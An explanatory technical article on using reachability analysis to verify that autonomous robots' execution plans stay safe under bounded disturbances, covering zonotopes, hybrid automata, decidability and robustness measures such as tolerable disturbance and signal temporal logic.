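# Reachability analysis for verifying how robust an autonomous system's execution plan is

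## What is an execution plan, and what does reachability analysis ask of it?

Reachability analysis is a family of mathematical methods for finding every state a system can reach, given where it may start and how strongly outside influences may push it off course. Engineers use it on autonomous machines such as driverless cars and planetary rovers. These machines often follow a plan based on a model of the world that is wrong in small ways. For example, a wheel slips, or a task takes eleven seconds instead of the ten in the model. Given limits on these errors, reachability analysis determines whether any combination of them could make the plan fail. Engineers can also use the reachable states to work out how much error a plan tolerates and, where a neural network chooses the actions, what conditions the network's outputs must meet.

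In the early 1980s, computer scientists began to prove facts about digital designs by exploring all their possible states. The hardware industry now widely uses this technique, called model checking. Reachability analysis extends it to quantities such as speed and position, whose values vary continuously and so can't be listed one by one. The plans come from a different field, automated planning, and the methods for neural networks come from a third.

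### Plans and the programs that run them

An execution plan is a set of actions with their order, timing and conditions. A program called the executive starts, times and stops the actions. *Lifecycle Verification of the NASA Ames K9 Rover Executive* (Giannakopoulou, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2005) describes the roughly 35,000 lines of code that ran plans on K9, an experimental Mars rover. The smallest element of a K9 plan is a task, which is one primitive action. Blocks group tasks, which may run at the same time, and branches hold alternatives. Each action can have conditions that must hold before it starts, while it runs and when it finishes, and a flag marks whether the plan should continue if the action fails.

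Dispatching means starting an action at the right moment. *Timeline-based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty* (2019) describes a dispatcher that checks each waiting part of the plan against its scheduled time and its dependencies on other parts, and sends the command once both are satisfied. Some executives, such as the one in *Drake* (2014), also choose between alternative courses of action while the plan is running. A recent executive for ROS 2, a common software framework for robots, checks an action's preconditions against the current state just before dispatching it. When an action fails, according to *Making Robots Play by the Rules* (2025), the system must determine whether the rest of the plan is still valid, whether an extra action such as a retry would repair it, or whether it needs a new plan.

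### Valid in the model

A state is a complete set of values for everything the model tracks at one moment, such as the robot's position, its battery charge, and whether its gripper is holding anything. Planning researchers define a good plan precisely in terms of states, and *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) takes its definitions from Howey and others (2004). A plan starts in state s₀ and applies the actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ in turn. It is *executable* if the precondition of each action aᵢ holds in the state sᵢ where the executive applies it. It is *valid* if it is executable and the goal holds in the final state sₙ. An executable plan produces exactly one sequence of states.

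That last property no longer holds when the plan runs in the real world, where noise, delay, drift and unexpected resource use make the actual sequence of states differ from the model's. Here, *disturbance* means any such difference that has a known bound. With disturbances, a single plan can produce many sequences of states, and the plan's validity in the model covers only one of them.

A plan can then fail because some action's precondition doesn't hold when the action is due, or because the goal doesn't hold at the end even though every action was applicable. *An Approach to Quantify Plans Robustness in Real-world Applications* (Percassi, Castellanos-Paez and colleagues, 2025) changes values in the initial state, runs the same plan again, and separates the runs that reach the goal from those that fail in each way. One of its examples is a car on a straight road that must stop between positions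 99 and 101. Accelerating and braking have no preconditions, so every plan for this car is always executable. But the model contains an estimated drag coefficient, and if the estimate is off, the car can carry out each action on time and still stop in the wrong place.

The executive should often replan when this happens, but Percassi and colleagues point out that replanning can take a lot of computation and disrupt operations already under way. It can also come too late. *Towards Efficient Anytime Computation and Execution of Decoupled Robustness Envelopes* (2019) considers an executive that stops dispatching when an action finishes outside its permitted window or has not started by its latest permitted time, then replans if the goals are still unmet. An executive without a proper check of this kind may not detect that an order can no longer arrive on time. It then carries on until it attempts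 the delivery, and by then the wasted preparation may have made recovery impossible. An analysis done before the plan starts would catch this, provided the limits it assumes on the errors are right.

### A vehicle with three steps to take

The following example is small enough to work through by hand, and later sections will do so. A vehicle moves along a line. Its state is a single number x, its position, and it starts somewhere between 0 and 1. In each step it moves by

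x' = x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1,

where x' is the position one step later, u is the movement that the plan commands and w is the disturbance, which can take a new value at every step. The plan is u = 3, 3, 2. After the third step the vehicle must be between 6 and 10.

### Forward and backward reachable sets

The general form of such a model is x' = f(x, u, w). The function f gives the next state from the present state x, the action u and the disturbance w. Write X₀ for the set of permitted starting states and W for the set of permitted disturbances; for the vehicle these are the intervals from 0 to 1 and from −0.1 to 0.1. A plan fixes the actions u₀, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁. The *forward reachable set* after k steps is then

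Rₖ = { xₖ : x₀ ∈ X₀, every wᵢ ∈ W, and xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ, wᵢ) for i = 0, …, k − 1 }.

Rₖ is the set of states that the system can reach in k steps from some permitted start under some permitted run of disturbances. (The definition carries over to continuous time, which much of the literature uses, with a differential equation in place of the step.) The plan meets its goal under every permitted disturbance exactly when Rₙ lies inside the goal set. It stays safe at every step exactly when none of R₀, …, Rₙ contains an unsafe state.

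Having a set for every step matters because a plan's path can end in the right place but cross a wall on the way. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) lists this coverage of transient behaviour as an advantage of the approach, particularly for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches such as gear changes.

One can also work from the other end. Choose a target set T and ask which starting states lead into it. With disturbances present this question has two readings:

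- Can-reach set: all x₀ from which *some* permitted disturbances bring the plan into T at step n.
- Must-reach set: all x₀ from which *all* permitted disturbances bring the plan into T at step n.

Both sets are called the *backward reachable set*, which causes a lot of confusion. The system should stay out of the can-reach set if T is an obstacle. If T is the goal, the plan is guaranteed to reach it from any start in the must-reach set.

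These definitions take the plan as fixed, but control engineers often leave the actions open as well. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (Wetzlinger and Althoff, 2023) defines two sets for this case. The first contains the states from which the target is unavoidable, meaning that for every choice of controls, some disturbance leads the system into it. The second contains the states from which the system can be steered into the target, meaning that a single choice of controls reaches it under every disturbance. Engineers use the unavoidable set to verify safety and the steerable set to design controllers. If the plan's own sequence of controls is the only one allowed, the unavoidable set becomes the can-reach set above, and the steerable set becomes the must-reach set.

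### What to do when the exact set is out of reach

The exact sets are easy to find for the vehicle, but this is unusual. Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues (2022) note in *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* that even for linear systems, exact computation is possible only in rare special cases. Goubault and Putot (2019), in *Inner and Outer Reachability for the Verification of Control Systems*, call it generally impossible for nonlinear systems. Practical methods therefore compute a simpler set that is guaranteed either to contain the exact set or to lie inside it.

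An *over-approximation*, also called an outer approximation, contains every state the system can reach and possibly some it can't. If none of these states is unsafe, the plan is safe. If some are, the plan's safety is unknown, because the system may not be able to reach any of the unsafe ones. An *inner approximation* contains only states the system can reach, so a single unsafe state in it proves the plan unsafe. Finding no unsafe states in it doesn't prove the plan safe, because it may leave out some reachable states.

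The algorithm by Wetzlinger and colleagues tightens both the outer and the inner set until one of them gives a definite answer. A user who has only the outer set must either accept the "unknown" or use more computation to get a more accurate result.

For backward sets, the choice between an outer and an inner approximation depends on the target. Wetzlinger and Althoff use an outer approximation when the target is an obstacle, since forbidding a few extra states restricts movement but doesn't reduce safety. They use an inner approximation when the target is a goal, because a state included by mistake would be wrongly treated as one from which the system can reach the goal. *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (2024) likewise lists finding starting states that satisfy a desired property as a use of backward inner approximations.

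A method is *sound* if it never declares an unsafe plan safe, under its stated assumptions. Methods usually achieve this by over-approximating the set of reachable states. A program that answered "unknown" to every question would also be sound, but it would prove nothing. The hard part is computing a set that is guaranteed to contain every reachable state and is still tight enough to prove something. The proof covers only runs that meet its assumptions. If it assumes |w| ≤ 0.1 and a gust moves the vehicle by 0.3 in one step, it no longer applies to that run.

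### Testing and proof

Most developers of autonomous robots use simulation instead. According to Meywerk (2023), in *Modelling, Verification and Test of High-Level Robotic Plans*, testing consists mainly of simulation plus a few runs on the real machine, and the test cases, which engineers usually pick by hand, often miss important edge cases as the software grows.

Choosing cases at random avoids the engineer's blind spots, but each simulation still tests only one run. A run of the vehicle depends on four numbers, the start and three disturbances. Trying ten values of each takes 10,000 runs and leaves the values in between untested. For this model, however, sixteen runs covering every combination of extreme values would be enough, because the final position is a plain sum. But if f is curved, the worst case can lie anywhere within the ranges, and no finite set of runs can rule out a failure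 without some knowledge of how f behaves between them. *Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (2020) notes that proving the absence of failures by sampling may take a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples, although confidence rises with each batch that finds none.

Reachability analysis considers all the runs together. For that reason, *Reachability-analysis-based verification for safety-critical hybrid systems*, a method description from the European research project VALU3S, presents it as an exhaustive alternative to random simulation.

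Giannakopoulou and colleagues used model checking to explore the design of the K9 rover's executive exhaustively. They found several faults in how its components communicated, including a race condition, an error that depends on which of two concurrent processes gets to a shared variable first. The developer changed the architecture as a result. Tests can easily miss such faults, which appear only under particular timings. The team explored the design rather than the code because designs are more abstract, and exploring code in full is typically intractable.

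Cost is the main argument for testing, and it is a strong one. Meywerk reports that formal verification fails in practice for complex plans and environments because of long running times, and turns to automated testing for those. A simulator also needs no equations that an analyst can reason about, only something to run. And if the aim is to show that a plan is bad, one failed run will do. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, call this search for a failing run falsification, and stress that finding none guarantees nothing. (Sampling can also estimate how *likely* a plan is to succeed, a different quantity from the worst case.)

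### When the rules are learned

So far, the actions have come from a list written in advance. In many newer robots, a neural network computes the action u from the current state. The network is a function built from layers of small units, and a common type of unit is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, so its output is max(0, a₁z₁ + … + aₘzₘ + b). With weights 2 and −1 and constant −3, the inputs 4 and 1 give 4, while the inputs 1 and 2 give a total of −3 and so an output of 0. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and training adjusts the weights and constants. Each unit is either active, passing its total on, or inactive, outputting zero. A ReLU network therefore follows one linear formula for each pattern of active and inactive units that can occur,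 which makes exact analysis possible in principle.

The phrase *learned rule* can mean the network itself, used as a policy that maps situations to actions without readable rules. It can also mean if-then rules extracted from a trained network, such as "if the gap is under 10 metres and the speed is over 5 metres per second, brake". The survey by Manganaris and colleagues covers several projects that extract rules by approximating a trained policy with a short program, because a program is easier to verify. In one, by Zhu and others (2019), the algorithm revises the program whenever verification produces a counterexample. A proof about the extracted rules holds for the robot if the robot runs those rules. If the network stays in control, the proof holds only with a bound on how far the network and the rules can differ.

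## How are the states a plan can reach computed?

For the vehicle with three steps, the calculation is a few additions. It starts somewhere in [0, 1]. The first command moves it by 3 and the disturbance adds anything from −0.1 to 0.1, so its lowest possible position after one step is 0 + 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 and its highest is 1 + 3 + 0.1 = 4.1. Doing the same for the other two commands gives

R₀ = [0, 1], R₁ = [2.9, 4.1], R₂ = [5.8, 7.2], R₃ = [7.7, 9.3].

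The vehicle had to finish between 6 and 10, and R₃ lies inside that range, so the plan works for every permitted start and disturbance. These sets are exact; for example, a vehicle that starts at 0 and loses 0.1 at every step ends at 7.7. The intervals widen by 0.2 per step because a fixed list of commands doesn't correct earlier errors.

The same arithmetic can be run backwards from the goal to find the starting positions. The commands add up to 8 and the disturbances to at most 0.3 in either direction. The must-reach set is the interval from −1.7 to 1.7, where a vehicle can start and be certain to reach the goal. The can-reach set is wider, from −2.3 to 2.3, because it includes starts from which the vehicle reaches the goal only if the disturbances push it the right way.

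### Linear systems and zonotopes

A robot's state usually has many components, such as position, speed and battery charge. If the next state depends linearly on the present one, the model is x' = Ax + Bu + w, where x, u and w are now lists of numbers and A and B are matrices. The reachable sets follow the rule

Rₖ₊₁ = A Rₖ ⊕ {B uₖ} ⊕ W.

Here A Rₖ is the set obtained by applying the matrix A to every point in Rₖ, and ⊕ is the Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of one element from each set. In the vehicle calculation, the sets were intervals. In higher dimensions, the difficulty is storing the sets. Listing corners soon becomes impractical, since a box in 20 dimensions has over a million of them.

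Many tools store zonotopes instead. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₚ, called its generators, and it contains every point

c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ, with each αᵢ between −1 and 1.

A box in 20 dimensions is a zonotope with only 20 generators. A matrix M maps a zonotope with centre c and generators g₁, …, gₚ to one with centre Mc and generators Mg₁, …, Mgₚ. The Minkowski sum of two zonotopes is also a zonotope, whose centre is the sum of their centres and whose generators are those of both. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) lists this closure under both operations as an advantage, along with how well zonotopes scale to high dimensions.

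Suppose the state is a position p and a speed v, and in each step p' = p + v and v' = v + w, where w is a disturbance with |w| ≤ 0.05. At the start, p is between 0 and 1 and v is between 2 and 2.2. This set of states is a zonotope with centre (0.5, 2.1) and generators (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.1). After one step, the centre is (2.6, 2.1), the generators are (0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1), and the disturbance adds a third generator, (0, 0.05), which makes the set a hexagon. The generator (0.1, 0.1) slants because faster vehicles have also travelled further. Two separate intervals for p and v would lose this connection.

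The largest position in this set is the center's position plus the absolute values of the generators' first components, which is 2.6 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0 = 3.2. For any direction d, the largest value of d·x over a zonotope, called the support function, is d·c + |d·g₁| + … + |d·gₚ|. Comparing it with a limit on d·x gives the margin to that limit. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) sometimes uses support functions in place of the full Minkowski sum, because every sum lengthens the list of generators and the added computation becomes critical over many steps.

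Because time is continuous, a robot could be clear of a wall at two successive time steps and hit it in between, so the analysis needs a set that covers the whole interval. One such set is the convex hull of the sets at both ends (the smallest convex set containing them), enlarged slightly to allow for curved paths. The convex hull of two zonotopes is generally not a zonotope. For example, the hull of a point and a line segment, which are both zonotopes, can be a triangle, which is not a zonotope because zonotopes are symmetric about their centres. *Over-approximating reachable tubes of linear time-varying systems* (2021) therefore computes zonotopes that contain every state reachable during the interval, and proves that the excess shrinks roughly in proportion to the time step.

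### The wrapping effect

A simpler scheme would be to draw the smallest upright box around each set before taking the next step. Boxes are easy to store and the method stays sound, but its errors compound. Suppose the initial set is a square that extends 1 unit from its centre along each axis, and the system rotates it by 45 degrees per step. After the first step, the square stands on its corner, and the upright box around it extends √2 ≈ 1.41 units. The second step rotates this larger box, and the new box around it extends 2 units. After eight steps, the true square is back where it began, with its size unchanged, while the computed box extends 16 units and has 256 times the area.

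This growth is called the wrapping effect. Kühn published work on how to avoid it in 1998, and Girard applied zonotopes to uncertain linear systems in 2005. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* cites both. Zonotopes eliminate the wrapping effect for the rotating square because their generators rotate with the set.

Disturbances partly bring back the wrapping effect. Each step adds generators, so a tool eventually has to shorten the list, often by replacing a group of generators with a box around them. The *order* is the number of generators divided by the number of dimensions. *RAZeR* (2026) illustrates how cutting the order to 1 after every step brings the wrapping effect back through repeated boxing. Keeping more generators limits the effect but slows the computation.

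### Nonlinear systems

For nonlinear systems, even one step can be hard to bound tightly. For example, when x is between 2 and 3, the function x² − x ranges over [2, 6]. Interval arithmetic, which replaces each number by a range, puts x² in [4, 9], subtracts [2, 3] and gets [1, 7]. This range is too wide because the calculation treats the two occurrences of x as if they could take different values.

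Taylor models reduce this loss. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the unknowns, such as the starting state, plus an interval that bounds everything the polynomial leaves out. Since the unknowns stay in the formula as symbols, terms that should cancel do cancel. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) proposes a related representation, which allows products and powers of the coefficients αᵢ so the sets can be curved.

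Time needs similar treatment when the model is a differential equation. Goubault and Putot (2022), in *RINO*, describe a standard two-stage method that they credit to Berz and Makino. Suppose drag slows a car according to dv/dt = −v², in suitable units, and its initial speed is 1. The first stage finds a crude interval that contains the speed throughout the next 0.1 units of time. The guess [0.9, 1] works because a car at those speeds slows by between 0.81 and 1 per unit of time, so a car starting at 1 can't leave the range within 0.1 units.

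The second stage expands the speed as a Taylor series. After 0.1 units of time it is

1 − 0.1 × 1² + (0.1²/2) × 2v³,

where v is the speed at some unknown moment during the step. The crude interval puts 2v³ between 1.458 and 2, so the new speed is between 0.9072 and 0.91. (The exact value is 1/1.1, about 0.9091.) The next step starts from this much narrower interval. When the starting speed is itself uncertain, the terms of the series become sets, which Goubault and Putot represent as zonotopes.

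### Proving that a plan fails

All these methods produce over-approximations, which can prove a plan safe but not unsafe. Goubault and Putot also compute inner approximations, using the slope of the function. For x² − x, the slope is 2x − 1, which lies between 3 and 5 when x is between 2 and 3. At the midpoint, 2.5, the function's value is 3.75. Moving 0.5 away from the midpoint changes the value by at most 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the range lies inside [1.25, 6.25]. The same move changes the value by at least 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the function is continuous, so it must take every value in [2.25, 5.25].

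If the safety limit were 5, the outer interval alone could give a false alarm, but the inner interval would prove that some permitted x breaks the limit. In one RINO benchmark, a neural network controls a two-variable system whose first variable must stay below 1. Both the inner and outer approximations exceed 1, so the violation is real. The gap between the two approximations also shows how much precision the method may have lost, since the true set lies between them.

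Inner approximations are harder to get. If the slope might be zero somewhere in the range, the guaranteed change is zero and the inner interval shrinks to a single value. Inner ranges computed separately for each output also can't always be combined. Suppose two outputs both equal the same unknown x, which lies between 0 and 1. Each output can take every value from 0 to 1, but the pair (0, 1) is impossible, so the square formed by the two ranges isn't an inner approximation. Goubault and Putot avoid this by requiring each output to cover its range whatever value the other output's assigned input takes. In one of their two-dimensional examples, this shrinks the guaranteed range of each output from [−0.68, 0.68] to [−0.64, 0.64], and the square formed by the smaller ranges is a valid inner approximation.

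### From a plan to an automaton

So far a single equation has governed every step, but a robot's plan usually switches between equations. Driving and drilling, for example, affect position and battery charge differently, and when the robot switches from one to the other depends on conditions. A hybrid automaton can represent this. It has a finite number of modes, each with its own equations and an invariant, a condition that must hold while the system stays in the mode. Jumps connect the modes. Each jump has a guard, the condition under which the system may take it, and may also reset some variables. To translate a plan into a hybrid automaton, each action, or each set of actions that run together, becomes a mode, and the conditions for starting and finishing actions become guards.

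*Safety Verification and Failure Analysis of Goal-Based Hybrid Control Systems* (Braman, 2009) gives the example of an unmanned aircraft that flies to a point and then holds its position. The guard allows the jump from flying to holding once the aircraft is near the point, and the invariant of the flying mode forces the jump when the aircraft arrives. The jump can happen at any time in between, so the analysis has to cover all of those times. The analysis follows the reachable set through the flying mode, takes the part that satisfies the guard, and continues from there in the holding mode.

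Intersecting a zonotope with a guard generally produces a set that isn't a zonotope. Star sets are better suited to guards, because they allow any linear constraints on the coefficients αᵢ and a guard adds one more. In a talk abstract in *Proceedings The 7th International Workshop on Symbolic-Numeric Methods for Reasoning about CPS* (Remke and Tran, 2022), Stanley Bak names such intersections and linear maps as the operations that must be efficient in high dimensions.

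Braman translated goal networks, plans modelled on the Mission Data System, a control architecture from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, into automata. A goal constrains one variable between two points in time, for example by limiting a rover's speed, and it can have several alternative tactics that depend on conditions such as sensor health. Each set of goals that can run together becomes a mode of the automaton. When the goals are completed, the automaton moves to the next stage of the plan. When a tactic fails, it moves to another tactic or to a safe stop. Braman proved that the automaton and the goal network have exactly the same executions, so a safety proof for one holds for the other.

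That result requires the time points to come in a fixed order and the executive to replace a failed tactic immediately. The actual Mission Data System keeps running the failed tactic while it reschedules, which can take several time steps, and the proof doesn't cover that delay.

Braman's rover plan had 21 goals that trigger control actions and became an automaton with 38 modes. Combined with models of the sensors and other equipment, it had over 200,000 discrete states, too many for the model checker PHAVer to handle exactly. PHAVer works on "linear hybrid automata", whose variables change at rates between constant bounds. Braman reduced the number of states to 3,726 by simplifying the models, for instance by letting the laser scanner's health change at random instead of deriving it from the position of the sun. PHAVer then found that the rover could reach states defined as unsafe, which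 included moving while its inertial sensor was off and its GPS was degraded. Braman added a tactic to the speed-limit goals, and the corrected plan passed, though it stops the rover in more situations than necessary.

A plan for a proposed airship on Saturn's moon Titan was much larger, with 544 modes and over 2.5 million discrete states. PHAVer couldn't verify it, although Braman says further abstraction might have helped, but Braman's own program, InVeriant, could. InVeriant doesn't have to build the jumps, which multiply fastest, because it only accepts plans in which every combination of observed conditions selects some tactic. It found a way the airship's power could fall below 10%. After Braman added a tactic for low power in weak sunlight, the plan passed. Converting the plan took about 15 minutes and checking it took about two. The result applies to a simplified model of the airship,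 but the analysis found a real design error in the plan.

If time is the only continuous quantity, a simpler model is enough: the timed automaton, in which every continuous variable is a clock and all clocks advance at the same rate. Hofmann (2023), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots*, builds one timed automaton from the plan and another from the robot's hardware, then runs them in parallel as a single automaton. In one example, the robot drives for 30 to 45 seconds and then picks up an object. Its camera takes 4 to 6 seconds to start, must be on during the pick, and must stay off during the drive except in the last 4 seconds. The plan contains no camera actions. A search for a path to the final state inserts the missing action, starting the camera at second 26 so that it is ready when the robot arrives at second 30.

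Hofmann proved that the combined automaton accepts exactly the timed runs that carry out the plan and satisfy all the constraints. The model checker UPPAAL did the search. For a 50-action plan with models of the camera, the gripper and four communication units, the automaton had 13,883 locations (the equivalent of modes) and the whole process took 41.7 seconds. For a 300-action plan with models of only the camera and gripper, it had 16,476 locations and the process took 53.1 seconds.

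These figures look much better than Braman's, but they are for an easier problem. Hofmann's method assumes that the robot controls every action and its duration, and it searches for one run that works. The schedule above depends on a drive of exactly 30 seconds. If the drive takes 40, which the model permits, the camera starts 14 seconds before arrival and breaks the rule. A robust plan has to work for every permitted duration. Hofmann also developed a method for that harder problem, in which the environment may determine the durations, but it scales badly. In a small household task, raising the minimum wait from 1 to 4 time units between lining up with a table and grasping a cup increased the average computing time from 10 to 334 seconds.

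### What no algorithm can decide

No algorithm, however long it runs, can decide for every hybrid automaton whether it can reach a given state. The standard proof uses an automaton with three variables to imitate a counter machine, a simple computer that stores whole numbers in two counters. Two variables represent the counters, and the third makes the automaton spend exactly one unit of time in each mode. Whether a counter machine halts is undecidable, so whether the automaton reaches the mode that represents halting is undecidable too.

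Henzinger, Kopke, Puri and Varaiya (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, studied which classes of hybrid automata have a decidable reachability problem. The problem is decidable for timed automata, but it is PSPACE-complete, so in practice the worst cases can take exponential time. Another decidable class allows each variable to change at any rate within fixed bounds, if the variable is reset whenever a jump changes those bounds. *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* notes that exact analysis is undecidable for many systems outside such classes, particularly nonlinear ones.

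This matters less for plans because the halting argument depends on runs of unlimited length, and most plans end after a known number of actions. With constant bounds on the rates and a fixed number of jumps, the exact computation always finishes. If a plan lets the executive retry a failed action indefinitely, the computation may not finish unless the analyst limits the retries.

Even with a time limit, reachability can be undecidable for nonlinear systems, because it can be undecidable whether a curved path exactly touches a boundary. Over-approximation avoids this problem by accepting "unknown" as an answer. δ-reachability instead relaxes the question by a small amount δ that the user chooses. The algorithm either proves that the unsafe states are unreachable or reports that the system could reach them if its conditions were loosened by δ. Such an algorithm exists for a very broad class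 of nonlinear functions, as long as time and the number of jumps are bounded. The second answer can be a false alarm about the exact model, but if δ is smaller than the errors the robot will encounter in practice, the plan probably needs changing anyway.

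## How does a pass-or-fail verdict become a continuous measure of robustness?

The vehicle's plan passes because its final positions, 7.7 to 9.3, all lie between 6 and 10. It would also pass if the highest were 9.999. To compare plans or improve one gradually, engineers need a number that rises as the plan gets safer. They commonly use either the distance between the system's states and the limits or the size of disturbance the plan can tolerate, and these two measures can rank plans differently.

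### Distance to the limit and size of the disturbance

The signed distance from a state to the edge of an allowed set is the ordinary distance, counted as positive if the state is inside the set and negative if it is outside. A plan's *robustness margin* is the smallest signed distance among the states the plan can reach when the requirement applies. The vehicle's lowest final position is 1.7 above the lower limit and its highest is 0.7 below the upper limit, so the margin is 0.7.

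The *tolerable disturbance* is the largest ε for which the plan still meets its requirement whenever each |w| ≤ ε. Under that bound, the vehicle's final position lies between 8 − 3ε and 9 + 3ε. The upper end reaches 10 when ε = 1/3, so the tolerable disturbance is 1/3 per step, over three times the 0.1 in the model.

Suppose another plan covers the distance in one step, with u = 8.4. Its final positions run from 8.3 to 9.5, so its margin is only 0.5. But its highest final position, 9.4 + ε, doesn't reach 10 until ε = 0.6, so the plan tolerates almost twice the disturbance per step.

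The rankings differ because disturbances add up over three steps. Without any disturbance, the three-step plan has a margin of 1 unit below the upper limit and the one-step plan has a margin of 0.6. Raising ε by 0.1 reduces the three-step plan's margin by 0.3 and the one-step plan's by 0.1, so the margins are 1 − 3ε and 0.6 − ε. They are equal at ε = 0.2, and the three-step plan's margin is larger only when ε is below that value. A plan's tolerable disturbance is the ε at which its margin falls to zero.

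The margin is the better measure if engineers trust the disturbance bound but are unsure of the limits. For example, if the map is wrong and the goal runs from 5.4 to 9.4, the three-step plan still works and the one-step plan may not. The tolerable disturbance is better if they doubt the bound. On a wet floor where the error can reach 0.4 per step, the three-step plan can end at 10.2, while the one-step plan ends at 9.8 at most.

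The result also depends on how ε enters the model. The comparison above gives both plans the same error per step, although one of them moves much further in a step. If the error is instead a percentage of the commanded movement, the three-step plan tolerates 12.5% and the one-step plan about 7%, so the ranking reverses again. Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani (2024), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems*, make this choice explicit. They fix a template for the set of disturbances, with one adjustable parameter, and look for the largest value of the parameter at which the system meets its requirement. (When several quantities vary independently, such as the durations of different tasks, the full answer is a region of values.)

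*Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) defines the tolerable disturbance for a single start and takes the smallest value over a set of starts. A vehicle that starts at 0 tolerates 2/3 per step and one that starts at 1 tolerates 1/3, so the plan's value for both starts is 1/3. If the system fails even without disturbances, the value is zero, which makes the measure a poor guide for repairing bad plans. For example, without disturbances, commands that add up to 9 only just reach the goal and commands that add up to 12 miss it by at least 2, but both plans get zero. Under the original disturbance bound of 0.1, their margins are −0.3 and −3.3, so the first is closer to working. *Robust STL Control Synthesis under Maximal Disturbance Sets* (2024) suggests measuring from a known set of disturbances instead, which allows negative values. A plan that tolerates 0.05 where engineers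 expect 0.1 would get −0.05.

### Searching for the tolerable disturbance

Any method that checks a plan against a fixed disturbance bound can also find the tolerable disturbance, by bisection. The search starts with a bound that passes and one that fails, tests the midpoint, and replaces one of the two. For the three-step plan, 0 passes and 1 fails. The next tests go as follows:

- 0.5 fails, because the vehicle can end at 10.5.
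- 0.25 passes, with a highest position of 9.75.
- 0.375 fails, at 10.125.
- 0.3125 passes, at 9.9375.

The answer is now between 0.3125 and 0.375. Each test halves the interval, so twenty tests narrow it by a factor of about a million.

Bisection relies on monotonicity, which means a plan that passes with one bound also passes with every smaller bound. This holds here because raising ε adds disturbances without removing any. It can fail for other templates, such as one where ε is the exact strength of a steady headwind. If the commands add up to 10, the vehicle can overshoot the goal in still air. With a headwind of 0.5 per step it always ends between 8.5 and 9.5, inside the goal, and with a headwind of 2 it falls short. A bisection starting from 0 and 2 would therefore have no passing bound to start from.

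The reachability software may also give inconsistent results. It might prove the plan safe for a bound of 0.3 but return "unknown" for 0.25 because it simplified the sets differently in the two runs. This is harmless because the proof for 0.3 covers every smaller bound. If the search treats "unknown" as a failure, the largest bound for which it proves the plan safe is a guaranteed lower limit on the tolerable disturbance.

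For a linear model and a requirement at a fixed time, division can replace the search. The worst-case position moves towards each limit in proportion to ε. Dividing the undisturbed position's distance from each limit by the rate of that movement per unit of ε gives the disturbance tolerable at that limit, and the smallest result is the tolerance overall. For the vehicle, the results are 2/3 at the lower limit and 1/3 at the upper one, so the tolerance is 1/3. Saoud and colleagues give exact solutions for linear systems that must be in a set at an exact time or stay safe over a finite period. For nonlinear systems, they use linear approximations or solvers that decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be satisfied. *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) extends the measure to systems with controllers. In the general nonlinear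 case, it relies on sampled scenarios, so its guarantee holds only with a certain probability.

### Requirements that extend over time

Many requirements concern more than the final state. For example, a robot may have to stay away from a wall throughout its journey and visit a charging point at some stage. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for such requirements. Its basic statements are predicates of the form p(x) ≥ 0, such as 10 − x ≥ 0 for "the position is at most 10". Engineers can use the following rules to give each requirement a numerical value as well as a pass-or-fail verdict.

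| Requirement | Value |
|---|---|
| p(x) ≥ 0 at a given step | p(x) at that step |
| not A | minus the value of A |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
| always A | the smallest value of A over the steps in question |
| eventually A | the largest value of A over the steps in question |

"A until B" combines these rules. Each step at which B might hold yields B's value at that step or A's lowest value up to then, whichever is smaller. The value of "A until B" is the largest of these results.

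Suppose the vehicle must always stay at or below 9, and must at some step be between 6 and 10. If it starts at 0.5 and meets no disturbance, its positions are 0.5, 3.5, 6.5 and 8.5. The distances below 9 are 8.5, 5.5, 2.5 and 0.5, and the "always" part takes the smallest, 0.5. The signed distances to the edge of the goal are −5.5, −2.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the "eventually" part takes the largest, 1.5. The whole requirement takes the smaller of these two values, 0.5.

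Fainekos and Pappas (2009) developed these rules for a related language, metric temporal logic, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. Their central theorem is that a perturbation smaller than the value's magnitude can't change the verdict. In the example, all four positions could move by up to 0.49, each in a different direction, and the run would still meet the requirement. This is because moving a state by less than 0.5 changes each signed distance by less than 0.5. If every number in a list changes by less than 0.5, so do the smallest and the largest, and flipping a sign doesn't affect the size of the change. The final value therefore also changes by less than 0.5 and stays above zero. The same argument shows that a run with value −0.5 still fails after any perturbation smaller than 0.5.

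The value can understate how much perturbation a run withstands, which is a safe error for a proof. The requirement "x ≤ 5 or x ≥ 5" holds for every x, so no perturbation can break it, but at x = 5.2 its value under the rules is only 0.2. Fainekos and Pappas accepted the underestimate in an earlier paper because the exact distance is hard to compute.

Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, added measures of robustness in time as well as in space. A robot that reaches a door one second before it closes may be perfectly positioned, but a slightly longer delay would make it fail. They also computed how these measures change with the system's parameters, which helps choose the next simulation when searching for a failure.

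### From one run to every run

A plan's value is the smallest value over all the runs it can produce. If this minimum is 0.5, the perturbation theorem covers each of those runs. With reachable sets, we can bound the minimum without listing the runs.

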